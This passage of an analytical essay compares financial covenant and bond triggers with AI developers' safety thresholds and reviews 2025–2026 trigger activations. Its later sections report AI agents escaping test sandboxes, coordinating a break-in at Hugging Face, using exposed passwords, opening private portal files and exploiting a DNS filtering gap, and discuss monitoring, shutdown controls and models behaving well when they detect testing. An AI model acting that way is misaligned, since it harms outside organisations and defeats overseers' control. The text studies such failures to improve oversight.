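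Changing a trigger isn't suspicious in itself. Anthropic has reworded its threshold for automated research twice, and banks and borrowers often change their contracts. But a borrower needs the lender's consent to change a loan contract. Also, in Gârleanu and Zwiebel's model, the less-informed party relaxes the restriction after it has had a chance to learn more. Anthropic was the better-informed party when it relaxed its own threshold for autonomous replication, and it didn't need anyone outside the company to agree, though it may well have been right.

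Laws can provide some of the enforcement that voluntary safety commitments lack. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large AI developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves. This is rather like a loan in which the borrower sets the covenants and a court enforces them.

Lenders seem to use tripwires less when they are hard to enforce. Honigsberg, Mutlu and Sadka (2015), in *State Contract Law and the Use of Accounting Information in Debt Contracts*, compared loans governed by different American states' laws. Where the law favoured borrowers, covenants based on income were less common, and lenders relied more on terms that don't require enforcing a control right, such as a credit limit tied to the value of the borrower's short-term assets. Christensen and Nikolaev similarly found fewer performance covenants where a company's accounts were a poor guide to its credit risk. Voluntary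 AI commitments have both problems, because their tests are a poor guide to catastrophic risk and nobody outside the company can enforce the response.

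## What happens when financial triggers are set too tight or too loose?

A tight covenant raises many false alarms, while a loose one may not be triggered until the borrower files for bankruptcy. American lenders have loosened their covenants greatly since the late 1990s, so economists have been able to count both false alarms and missed warnings.

### Tight triggers and cheap waivers

*Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis* (Dichev and Skinner, 2002) found that private lenders set covenants tightly and use them as "trip wires". Breaches were fairly common and didn't necessarily mean that the borrower was in financial distress.

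Dichev and Skinner probably counted too many breaches, because they worked from commercial databases. They relied on net worth and current ratio covenants, and Ferracuti and co-authors found in *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* (2024) that about nine in ten estimated breaches of these types hadn't happened.

In *Losing Control* (2023), Griffin, Nini and Smith studied breaches that companies reported themselves, and read the filings to see what the lender did next. They counted a breach as a true alarm if the lender raised the interest rate, cut the credit, demanded repayment, or made the company sell assets or raise capital. They counted it as a false alarm if the lender only granted a waiver. A company that went bankrupt within a year without a breach counted as a miss. The table shows their results for 1997 to 2019, per 1,000 companies per year.

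| | In distress | Not in distress |
|---|---|---|
| New breach | 25 | 29 |
| No breach | 11 | 936 |

The covenants caught about 69 percent of the companies in distress, but only 46 percent of the alarms were true.

These figures depend on the lenders' judgement, since a careless lender that waived a serious breach would make a true alarm look false. But the lenders seem to have told serious breaches from harmless ones. On average, the companies that got a plain waiver had less debt and more cash than the other companies in breach, and their operations were bringing in money while the others' were losing it. Harmless breaches may be even more common than the table suggests because, as *The market response to implied debt covenant violations* points out, managers can often get a waiver before they have to disclose the breach.

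Lenders tolerate so many false alarms because a waiver is cheap. Suppose handling a breach of a $300 million loan costs $200,000 in staff time and legal fees, and stepping in early saves the lender $30 million if the company is heading for bankruptcy. The lender should then investigate any alarm with more than about a 0.7 percent chance of being true.

In *Renegotiation Costs and Debt Contract Design*, Dyreng, Ferracuti and Morris (2025) tested this reasoning using a tax change that made loans cheaper to renegotiate. Afterwards, lenders and borrowers agreed to covenants that were more likely to be breached. They also used fewer automatic interest rate changes, which suggests that automatic responses and renegotiation are partly substitutes.

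It is less clear how often lenders take no action after a breach. Bird, Ertan and colleagues (2022), in *Lender Forbearance*, estimated that lenders enforce only about 11 percent of breaches, and more when credit is tight. They also quote a lender from 1975 who refused a borrower's request, or asked for something in return, in no more than about 5 percent of cases. But Ferracuti and co-authors could not reproduce the 2022 result with more accurate data on breaches. Most of the apparent leniency came from breaches that never happened. Griffin and colleagues' finding that nearly half of reported breaches led to real consequences is probably a better guide.

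### Manipulation near the threshold

A company about to breach a covenant can sometimes avoid the breach by changing its accounts, for example by delaying the write-down of a bad investment. If no companies did this, the number of companies should change smoothly from just below the threshold to just above it. An excess of companies just on the safe side suggests manipulation.

Dichev and Skinner found clear evidence that companies manage their figures to avoid a breach. *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations* (Bordeman and Demerjian, 2022) found the same for 2000 to 2019, but not for the most common covenant, which limits debt relative to earnings. Ferracuti and co-authors found bunching near the threshold in the figures companies disclosed, but not in the database estimates for the same loans.

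Managers have good reason to make accounting adjustments to avoid breaching debt covenants. According to *Earnings Management to Avoid Debt Covenant Violations and Future Performance*, breaches are costly for shareholders, while there is only limited evidence that these adjustments impose significant costs.

This manipulation also weakens some of the evidence that covenants change what companies do. Chava and Roberts assumed that companies just above and just below a threshold were much alike, which is doubtful if some had adjusted their figures to stay above it. Ferracuti and co-authors still found that companies in breach invest less, but the fall came from companies far from the threshold, so they argue that this result can't show that breaches reduce investment. The problem affects Nini and colleagues' findings less because they rest on reported breaches.

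Outsiders would struggle to detect similar behaviour by AI developers. Ferracuti and co-authors examined about 18,000 covenants, but a developer may test only a few major models a year. A model's score just under an alert threshold may reflect luck, a real difference in ability or weak elicitation.

### Two decades of loosening

The share of American public companies reporting a breach of a financial covenant fell by about 70 percent between 1997 and 2019. Griffin and colleagues report that the average number of financial covenants per loan fell from about 2.75 to just over 1.5. The room before a breach of each loan's tightest covenant also roughly tripled.

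| | 1997–2003 | 2012–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with a new breach each year | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Companies in distress | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Healthy companies that breached | About 5% | About 0.5% |
| Distressed companies that breached | 72% | 52% |

The fall in false alarms explains 61 percent of the decline in breaches, and the fall in distress another 25 percent. The remaining 14 percent comes from covenants missing a larger share of distressed companies, 48 percent in the later period compared with 28 percent in the early one.

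Some of the improvement came from lenders moving their covenants from balance-sheet measures towards cash flow, which seems to separate healthy companies from distressed ones more accurately. Griffin and colleagues estimate that this greater accuracy would have reduced the breach rate to 5.4 percent if lenders and borrowers had kept weighing false alarms against misses as before, which accounts for less than half of the actual fall. They find no further gain in accuracy after 2011, so they attribute the later rise in misses to a greater willingness to accept them.

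Griffin and colleagues' estimates of distress and expected costs imply that, in the early period, lenders and borrowers chose thresholds as if a miss cost about 5.6 times as much as a false alarm. By the later period, the ratio was about 1.8. Both ratios depend on the study's assumption that the financial measures follow a bell curve.

Much of the change has an innocent explanation. Borrowers were larger and healthier by the end. Loans were also spread among more lenders, who find it harder to agree on a waiver, so a false alarm costs more. Visible changes like these in the loan market, together with the fall in distress, explain 68 percent of the decline in breaches. Griffin and colleagues think investors' optimism in the 2010s accounts for part of the rest.

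They also used 403 bankruptcies to measure how much lenders lose when no breach is reported before a company fails. In the wider bankruptcy data, creditors recovered an average of 54 percent of what they were owed. About half of the 403 companies had reported a breach in the year before bankruptcy, and creditors of the rest recovered 7 to 11 percentage points less than creditors of those that had. Some of this gap may exist because companies that collapse suddenly are harder to rescue.

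For lenders as a group, the cost was small because few companies went bankrupt. Griffin and colleagues put the extra loss from misses at 0.14 percent of the total lent in 2012 to 2019, rising to 0.75 percent if a tenth of borrowers failed. A bank can spread such losses over thousands of loans and recover them through interest. An AI developer can't spread or recover the losses from a catastrophe this way, so the success of looser covenants is a poor argument for looser safety triggers.

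Lenders also adjust their triggers for reasons that have little to do with the borrower. *The Supply-Side Determinants of Loan Contract Strictness* (Murfin, 2012) found that banks write tighter contracts than their peers after defaults among their own loans, even if the defaults were in other industries and regions. Christensen and colleagues found that after such defaults, lenders tighten performance covenants but not capital covenants. One interpretation is that recent losses make a bank doubt its ability to pick good borrowers. An AI developer with the same habit would loosen its triggers after a few quiet years, even though quiet years are weak evidence of safety, as the arithmetic at the start showed.

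### Covenant-lite loans

Most of the covenants described so far are maintenance covenants, which the borrower must satisfy all the time. Covenant-lite loans replace them with incurrence covenants, which apply only if the borrower takes a specific action, such as taking on more debt. A collapse in earnings alone doesn't breach the contract. By the early 2020s, roughly nine in ten new American loans to heavily indebted companies were covenant-lite.

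Tung (2022), in *Do Lenders Still Monitor*, cites the complaint that covenant-lite loans take away the lenders' "canary in the coal mine". But these loans still have some restrictions. Bräuning, Ivashina and Ozdagli (2022), in *High-Yield Debt Covenants and Their Real Effects*, found that companies cut investment sharply when they cross an incurrence threshold, even though the owners keep control. For AI commitments, this suggests that a trigger can change behaviour without handing control to anyone. However, a borrower that ignores the restriction is in default, and its lenders can enforce the contract.

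Berlin, Nini and Yu (2020), in *Concentration of Control Rights in Leveraged Loan Syndicates*, found that when companies had covenant-lite loans, their credit lines almost always kept maintenance covenants. The banks providing the credit line can then grant a waiver or demand changes without consulting hundreds of investors. This keeps an early warning in place and makes false alarms easier to resolve.

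It is hard to tell how much covenant-lite terms reduce recoveries. Moody's, a credit rating agency, predicted in 2018 that lenders with the first claim on a company's assets would recover about 61 percent in the next downturn, compared with a historical average of 77 percent. It attributed the drop to looser terms and to companies having less junior debt to absorb the first losses. Stronger companies also get covenant-lite terms more easily, which may hide some of the harm. Griffin and colleagues' gap of 7 to 11 points is a closer measure of how much lenders lose without an early warning, although it is a gap between companies with and without a breach, not between loans with and without covenants.

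### Credit Suisse's contingent bonds

Contingent bonds are meant to rescue a failing bank at its investors' expense. If a trigger fires, the bonds turn into shares or become worthless, so the bank owes less. Credit Suisse had about 16 billion Swiss francs of the kind that become worthless.

The numerical trigger was a capital ratio, which compares a bank's own funds with its risk-weighted assets. The trigger would fire if the ratio fell below 7 percent, or 5.125 percent for some of the bonds. At the end of 2022, Credit Suisse's ratio was 14.1 percent. On 15 March 2023, the Swiss central bank and the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, said that the bank met its capital and liquidity requirements. Four days later, the government announced an emergency sale to UBS.

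Credit Suisse's trigger did not fire because it was tied to the bank's capital ratio, which falls when a bank loses money on its assets. The bank was instead failing because customers no longer trusted it and were withdrawing their deposits. A threshold twice as high might have fired, but it would also have fired at many sound banks.

Another clause in the contracts made the bonds worthless after a "viability event", which could include the bank needing extraordinary government support to avoid failure. FINMA relied on this clause and an emergency ordinance to order Credit Suisse to write off all the bonds. Shareholders, who normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs.

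The Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled the write-off unlawful in a decision published on 14 October 2025. It held that no viability event had occurred, because Credit Suisse still had enough capital, and that the emergency ordinance was not a valid basis for the order. It did not decide whether the bondholders would get their money back. FINMA and UBS said they would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, so the ruling was not final.

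A discretionary clause is useful when the numerical trigger misses something, and FINMA was able to act over a weekend. But the court cited the bank's healthy capital as a reason the clause didn't apply. An AI developer that keeps a general power to halt training should therefore state that the power applies even when a model has passed every test.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017, the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds to fund poor countries' responses to epidemics. Investors received high interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. The bonds and similar contracts together provided up to $425 million of cover.

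For Ebola, the conditions included at least 250 deaths, with at least 20 of them in a second country. The outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018 had killed more than 250 people by the end of that year and more than 2,200 by the time it ended in June 2020. Only a handful of people died in neighbouring Uganda, so the bonds paid nothing, though a separate cash fund provided some help.

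The second-country rule would have suited the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016, which killed thousands of people in each of three countries. In Congo, it made the payment depend on deaths across the border. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, called the bonds "designed to fail in Ebola" in the title of a 2019 essay. She objected that money tied to a death count arrives after the best time to contain an outbreak.

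COVID-19 triggered a World Bank payment, but late. By the end of February 2020, it had killed more than 2,500 people, including more than 20 in Iran. The scheme's rules also required 12 weeks to pass from the start of the outbreak, which meant waiting until 24 March if it started on 31 December. After that, cases had to be growing in the poorer countries the scheme covered. On 17 April, when the world had more than 2 million confirmed cases, the firm responsible for the calculations confirmed that the outbreak met every condition. Ten days later, the World Bank divided $195.84 million among 64 countries.

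Strict, public conditions were hard to manipulate, and they made investors willing to accept less interest because they reduced the chance of losing money. But each extra condition made the trigger more likely to miss a real emergency. If four independent conditions would each be met in time in 90 percent of real emergencies, all four would be met in only 66 percent. The growth condition also relied on testing, so a country that could test few people might appear to have little growth in cases. The World Bank let the bonds expire in July 2020 and dropped its plans for a second issue.

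### Triggers tied to a market price

A share-price trigger is attractive for contingent bonds because share prices react within minutes, while banks calculate their capital ratios from accounts that may be months old. *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2015) showed that such a trigger can fail because investors take it into account when they value the shares.

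Suppose a bank has 10 shares and owes $10 on contingent bonds, which convert if the share price falls to $5 or less. After paying its other debts, the bank has $70 left for shareholders and bondholders.

If the bonds would convert into 10 new shares, two share prices are possible. Investors who expect no conversion value each share at $6 ($60 divided by 10), which is above the $5 trigger, so the bonds don't convert. Investors who expect conversion value each share at $3.50 ($70 divided by 20), which is below the trigger, so the bonds convert. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, so the trigger may fire just because investors expect it to.

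If the bonds would instead become worthless, there may be no consistent price. Suppose only $55 is left. Without the write-off, each share is worth $4.50, so the trigger should fire. But the write-off raises each share's value to $5.50, so the trigger shouldn't have fired.

Both problems disappear if conversion moves no value between shareholders and bondholders. In this example, the bonds would have to convert into exactly 2 shares, worth $10 at the trigger price. Sundaresan and Wang point out that such a conversion can't punish a bank's managers for taking too much risk.

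In *Market-Triggered Changes in Capital Structure*, Glasserman and Nouri (2016) are more optimistic. They show that continuous trading largely rules out multiple prices, because the share price adjusts as it approaches the trigger. Their result still requires the consequences of hitting the trigger to match its direction, which in practice means that conversion should hurt shareholders.

A trigger based on forecasts of AI risk could have the same problem. Suppose developers agreed to halt if forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe within a year above 10 percent, and the true chance is 12 percent without a halt and 4 percent with one. Forecasters who expect a halt will say 4 percent, so nobody halts, while forecasters who expect no halt will say 12 percent, so everyone does. The developers could instead ask for the chance of a catastrophe assuming no halt, but if they then halted, nobody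 could check that forecast.

### What carries over to AI triggers

Tight triggers work in lending because someone can investigate an alarm quickly and waive it at little expense. An AI developer could get some of this benefit by making the first response an outside review with a deadline and letting the reviewers clear the model. If the only possible response is a full halt, the developer has the same reason to set the trigger loosely as a large group of lenders does.

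A more gradual response would also reduce the temptation to manipulate testing. A developer whose model scores 99 has a strong reason to stop testing if a score of 100 means losing a year's revenue. It has less reason to stop if a score of 90 already requires better security and each further step adds slightly to the requirements. Pricing grids in many loans work this way.

Developers should also test a trigger against dangers unlike the one that inspired it. The World Bank's rule suited an epidemic that crossed borders, and the Swiss ratio suited a bank with bad assets. Developers might ask whether a biological weapons trigger would fire if the model helped an expert instead of a novice, or if the attacker combined two models that had each passed testing. A written scenario is much weaker evidence than a real crisis, but it can reveal a condition that would prevent the trigger from firing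 when needed.

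## What happened when AI developers' triggers fired?

Developers' triggers fired at least nine times between early 2025 and November 2026. The table includes both alert and capability thresholds, and Astra appears twice because OpenAI's assessment of it changed.

| Date | Model | Trigger | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cyberattacks | Test results above the alert level but below the capability threshold | More frequent tests and faster work on safeguards |
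| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's threshold for basic weapons | Anthropic could not rule it out | Stronger safeguards and security at release |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's High threshold for biology | No definitive evidence, treated as High as a precaution | Stronger biology safeguards at release |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity | Treated as High as a precaution | Stronger cyber safeguards at release |
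| 7 August 2026 | Astra | OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity | OpenAI could not rule it out | Some internal work paused, with stricter security and monitoring |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | The same threshold | Working attacks on well-protected software | Release with limited access to the strongest cyber abilities |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1, Anthropic's current threshold for basic weapons | Anthropic's own assessment | Safeguards for that level |
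| 5 November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity | Hundreds of previously unknown software flaws | Release to a small group of vetted customers |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic's models in general | Anthropic's threshold for automated research | Overall pace of progress and a forecast | Declaration in a company filing |

In four of these cases, the developer acted without establishing that the model was dangerous. No developer cancelled a model because a trigger fired, and only the Astra alarm in August led to a pause in development. Developers usually released the model with more safeguards.

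### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it had not applied to any earlier model. The trigger tied to ASL-3 was the company's threshold for basic weapons, which at the time covered radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical and biological ones.

The most direct test was a planning exercise. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the internet group an average of 25 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent. Anthropic's system card for the model reports this as a 2.53-fold improvement. The company considered anything up to 2.8-fold acceptable and thought a 5-fold improvement would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below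 the lower threshold, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the danger.

This seems right given how small the groups were. Each average had a margin of 13 points either way. If the internet group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the ratio would have been 2.86, above the threshold, with no change in the Opus 4 group's plans.

The exercise could fail to clear Opus 4, but it couldn't have shown that the model was over the upper line of 5 times. The internet group scored 25 percent, so even perfect plans from the other group would have been only 4 times as good. Anthropic's alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points.

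Other tests gave mixed results.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% counts against the danger, above 80% counts for it | 83% and 72%, allowing five attempts |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Match or beat experts on more than 80% | Beat experts on 17, one fewer than the previous model |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, but so was the previous model |
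| Four sets of questions on laboratory skills | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Designing DNA that works and gets past suppliers' screening | Both, for at least one pathogen | Never both |

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the model over three days. They found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but the model made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. In the planning exercise, every participant's plan had a critical failure.

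Anthropic was unsure how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge, or how far an improvement on a written test would carry over to a real attack. It relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates.

Anthropic never claimed that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. In its announcement, it called the protections a precaution and said it might remove them if further testing cleared the model. The protections included more than 100 security controls, as well as classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for weapons content and block it in real time. One of the security controls limits how fast data can leave the servers that hold the model's weights, so that copying such a large file would take a thief long enough that somebody might notice.

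Anthropic announced no delay to the release. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had started preparing the safeguards while its newest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which didn't need them. The safeguards reportedly required a moderate amount of extra computing and occasionally blocked a legitimate question. If Anthropic had started building them only after the tests, the same results might have delayed the release for months.

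### Could the models help novices in a laboratory?

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, questioned whether tests like Anthropic's measure the risk of amateurs developing biological weapons. A plan on paper can't show whether its writer could carry it out.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with or without help from AI models. Of those with help, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without.

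Those percentages correspond to about four and five people. With so few successes, a standard 95 percent interval for the ratio between the groups runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The models might have made novices anywhere from much less likely to nearly three times as likely to finish.

The results for individual tasks are more informative because more people succeeded at them. Hong and colleagues estimated that help from a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval was wide enough to include the possibility of no benefit. A gain of that size, if real, could matter because a model that multiplied the chance of success at each of three independent steps by 1.4 would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7. The trial found no sign of such an effect on the whole sequence, though it was too small to exclude one.

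The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026. A newer model might diagnose a failed experiment that an older one couldn't, and novices may also have become better at asking for help. But the tested models were of the same generation as Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, so the trial is about the best evidence for judging those two activations. Its results make it somewhat more likely that both were false alarms.

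The laboratory trial also supports Anthropic's own warning that written exercises are a much weaker proxy than practical work. The planning exercise suggested a large benefit from Opus 4, while the trial found no clear benefit from models of its generation. These results don't contradict each other, because a model can greatly improve someone's plan without teaching them practical skills such as keeping cells alive.

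### GPT-6 Astra

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out this level of ability in Astra. It paused internal work on Astra where that work didn't yet meet stricter security rules. It also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools). The monitors read the model's written reasoning and alert security staff to risky actions.

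OpenAI spent the next few weeks collecting better evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. This was weak evidence because the model might have seen the answers in training. So OpenAI built another version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

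In expert-led tests, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack. Opening a single web file let the attack run commands on the computer. On a well-protected operating system, Astra found a way for an ordinary user to take full control. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

This is much stronger evidence than Anthropic had for Opus 4, because the attacks worked. Deciding whether the model met the threshold still took some judgement, because the first condition refers to "many" critical systems and the detailed examples cover only browser software and an operating system. Experts also led some of the tests, so it is hard to tell how much the model could have done without them.

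It was less certain whether the safeguards were good enough for release. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account checks would have to catch most of the remaining 8.5 percent. OpenAI judged that the combined safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and released the model within days.

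At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that, for everyone else, the safeguards might mistakenly block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. These are also false alarms, but they come from the safeguards and would happen even though OpenAI was right about Astra's abilities.

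OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks. Its announcements don't give the original planned release date, so outsiders can't work out how long the delay was. The monitoring also required ongoing computing power, which OpenAI estimated at roughly 20 percent of that used to run the monitored models.

GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, received the same rating in November. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to help develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Knowing about these flaws would help attackers, but it also helps the people who maintain the software. OpenAI responded to the rating by restricting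 who could use the model.

### Which alarms were false?

An alarm is hard to call true or false when the developer says it raised the alarm because it couldn't rule out the risk. Anthropic was surely right that its tests hadn't ruled out the risk from Opus 4, whether or not the model was dangerous.

Events after the release reveal little about whether the model was dangerous. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it is. A dangerous model would contribute to a visible attack in 5 percent of years without safeguards and 1 percent of years with them, while a harmless one never would. After a year with safeguards and no visible attack, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only to 19.8 percent, because the developer can't tell whether the safeguards stopped an attack or there was none to stop.

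Other evidence can separate the two explanations. The developer can retest the old model with better tests and its safeguards off, or look at the requests that the safeguards blocked. Blocked requests show that somebody tried to misuse the model, but not that they would have succeeded. If openly released models without comparable safeguards reach the same level of ability and circulate for years, and novices still can't do anything dangerous with them, the original alarm was probably false.

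Until such evidence arrives, "unresolved" is a more accurate label for a precautionary activation than "success" or "false alarm". This applies to both Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, although the laboratory trial's results lean towards false alarms.

Astra is easier to classify. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out Critical abilities, and 25 days later it confirmed them, so the August alarm was correct by the capability threshold. OpenAI was judging its own alarm, but the working attacks are strong evidence that the alarm was right. The tests can't show whether Astra would have caused severe harm without its safeguards.

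The February activation for GPT-5.3-Codex is best judged as a forecast about later models. OpenAI didn't establish that GPT-5.3-Codex could do severe harm, but about seven months later it confirmed far greater cyber abilities in Astra. Because of the early activation, it had two generations of safeguards to build on by then, even if the alarm was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex. Google DeepMind's alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro was likewise a warning about the models that would follow.

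Whether a precaution was a good decision also depends on its downsides. A small chance of danger was enough to justify Anthropic's use of ASL-3, because the safeguards were mostly ready and didn't delay the release. The decision would still be reasonable if Opus 4 turned out to be harmless. A six-month halt on the same evidence would have been much harder to defend.

### What did the thresholds miss?

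In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to METR's investigation, as summarised in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the break-in.

In an earlier case, on 18 June, an agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal and opened both public and private files. Australian authorities said it reached no personal data. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI discovered this only on 11 August, 54 days later. If OpenAI had noticed at once, it would have had a few weeks' warning before the attack on Hugging Face.

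More cases emerged as OpenAI searched its records. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported a further batch on 16 September. The company also notified dozens of outside organisations that its agents had bypassed security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems. Some agents had used exposed passwords, and others had got past subscription barriers. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

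In the incidents that OpenAI has described in detail, agents exceeded their permissions while working on ordinary assignments or tests. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds measure how much harm a model's abilities could do, not how likely the model is to overstep its limits, so they weren't designed to detect this behavior.

The thresholds had given a partial warning. OpenAI had been treating its strongest models as High in cybersecurity since February, so it knew they could be dangerous. But its framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. Astra, the first model to get that rating, wasn't involved in the Hugging Face break-in, so the agents that did break in were below the Critical threshold.

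OpenAI believes that the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the incident. If so, the company had suitable protections, but its trigger didn't require them for the test. Its monitoring had focused on internal use of its strongest models and on major training runs, and didn't cover every run in which a model could use tools.

OpenAI's framework is about severe harm, and a break-in at one company is far from the catastrophes it describes, so arguably no threshold should have fired. But the episode showed that agents could leave a test environment and coordinate an attack without anyone telling them to. A framework that requires nothing during development until a model is capable of unprecedented harm leaves very little safety buffer against that kind of failure.

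A test of behaviour might have given better warning. After the incident, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the same cyber test and added decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. A result like Sol's in June would have been a good reason to strengthen the test environment before running hundreds of agents in it. Astra's result is encouraging but less conclusive, since a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

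### The training run of 20 September

OpenAI's stricter controls didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was supposed to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only stored copies of web pages. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it tried and failed to reach other search engines directly. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used that gap to contact a public chatbot.

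OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quotes the company's admission that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Once that assumption failed, the argument no longer supported the training run. An assumption in a safety case can work as a trigger, provided somebody checks it and stops the activity if it fails.

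Monitoring detected the September escape about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours. In August, it had published a rule that if staff couldn't establish within 30 minutes that one of its most serious alerts was false, they should pause the activity. Either staff didn't follow the rule or nobody had classed the alert as serious enough for it to apply.

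The second explanation is plausible because OpenAI found that its system had rated some similar cases as less severe than they were. In some of them, the system had treated an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as a sign that the agent hadn't got out. This was a poor proxy because an agent can reach an outside service without getting anything useful from it.

OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the monitoring model can give that order itself, and if Control Room fails, the models it covers stop as well. Faster shutdown alone would have saved little time in September, because a person was looking at the alert within 20 minutes. Letting the monitor stop a run could save hours, but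 would also interrupt some harmless runs.

### Which pauses followed a capability threshold?

News reports often treat OpenAI's pauses of 2026 as one long reaction to dangerous models. They had different causes.

| What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules | Capability threshold | Until each piece of work met the rules, with many still on hold on 18 August |
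| Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Hugging Face incident | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical rating | Until 28 August |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Training run of 20 September | 11 days |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra | Alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended | Shelved |

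The causes of the August pauses overlap. In its 18 August post, OpenAI cited both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down. In its September post, it said the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident. Because the security work served both purposes, it isn't possible to say exactly how much delay the threshold alone caused.

The broadest pause clearly followed an incident. It lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and training resumed on 1 October without access to the live internet. The model involved in the incident did not return to training. OpenAI had said it would pause until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had run more simulated attacks on its systems. This has the form of an if-then commitment, but OpenAI wrote it after the incident.

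OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done worse in safety tests than Astra, according to Exame, which cites the Wall Street Journal. These tests of behaviour stopped a release before any known harm to outsiders, which none of the capability thresholds in the table had done. Other developers can't copy the trigger because the reports don't give the score the model needed for release.

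Some slowdowns had no such trigger. Anthropic said its six-week delay to training new models was independent of any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

In these few cases, capability thresholds mostly changed the conditions under which OpenAI and Anthropic released their models, while incidents stopped more of the work. That may be because an incident is much harder to dispute than a test result. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A developer would then have to justify continuing even if no threshold had been crossed and no incident had occurred.

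## Do false alarms weaken the response to later warnings?

The "cry wolf" hypothesis, named after Aesop's fable, is that each false alarm makes people less likely to act on the next warning. If this is true of AI triggers, a false alarm makes later alarms less useful as well as causing an unnecessary delay.

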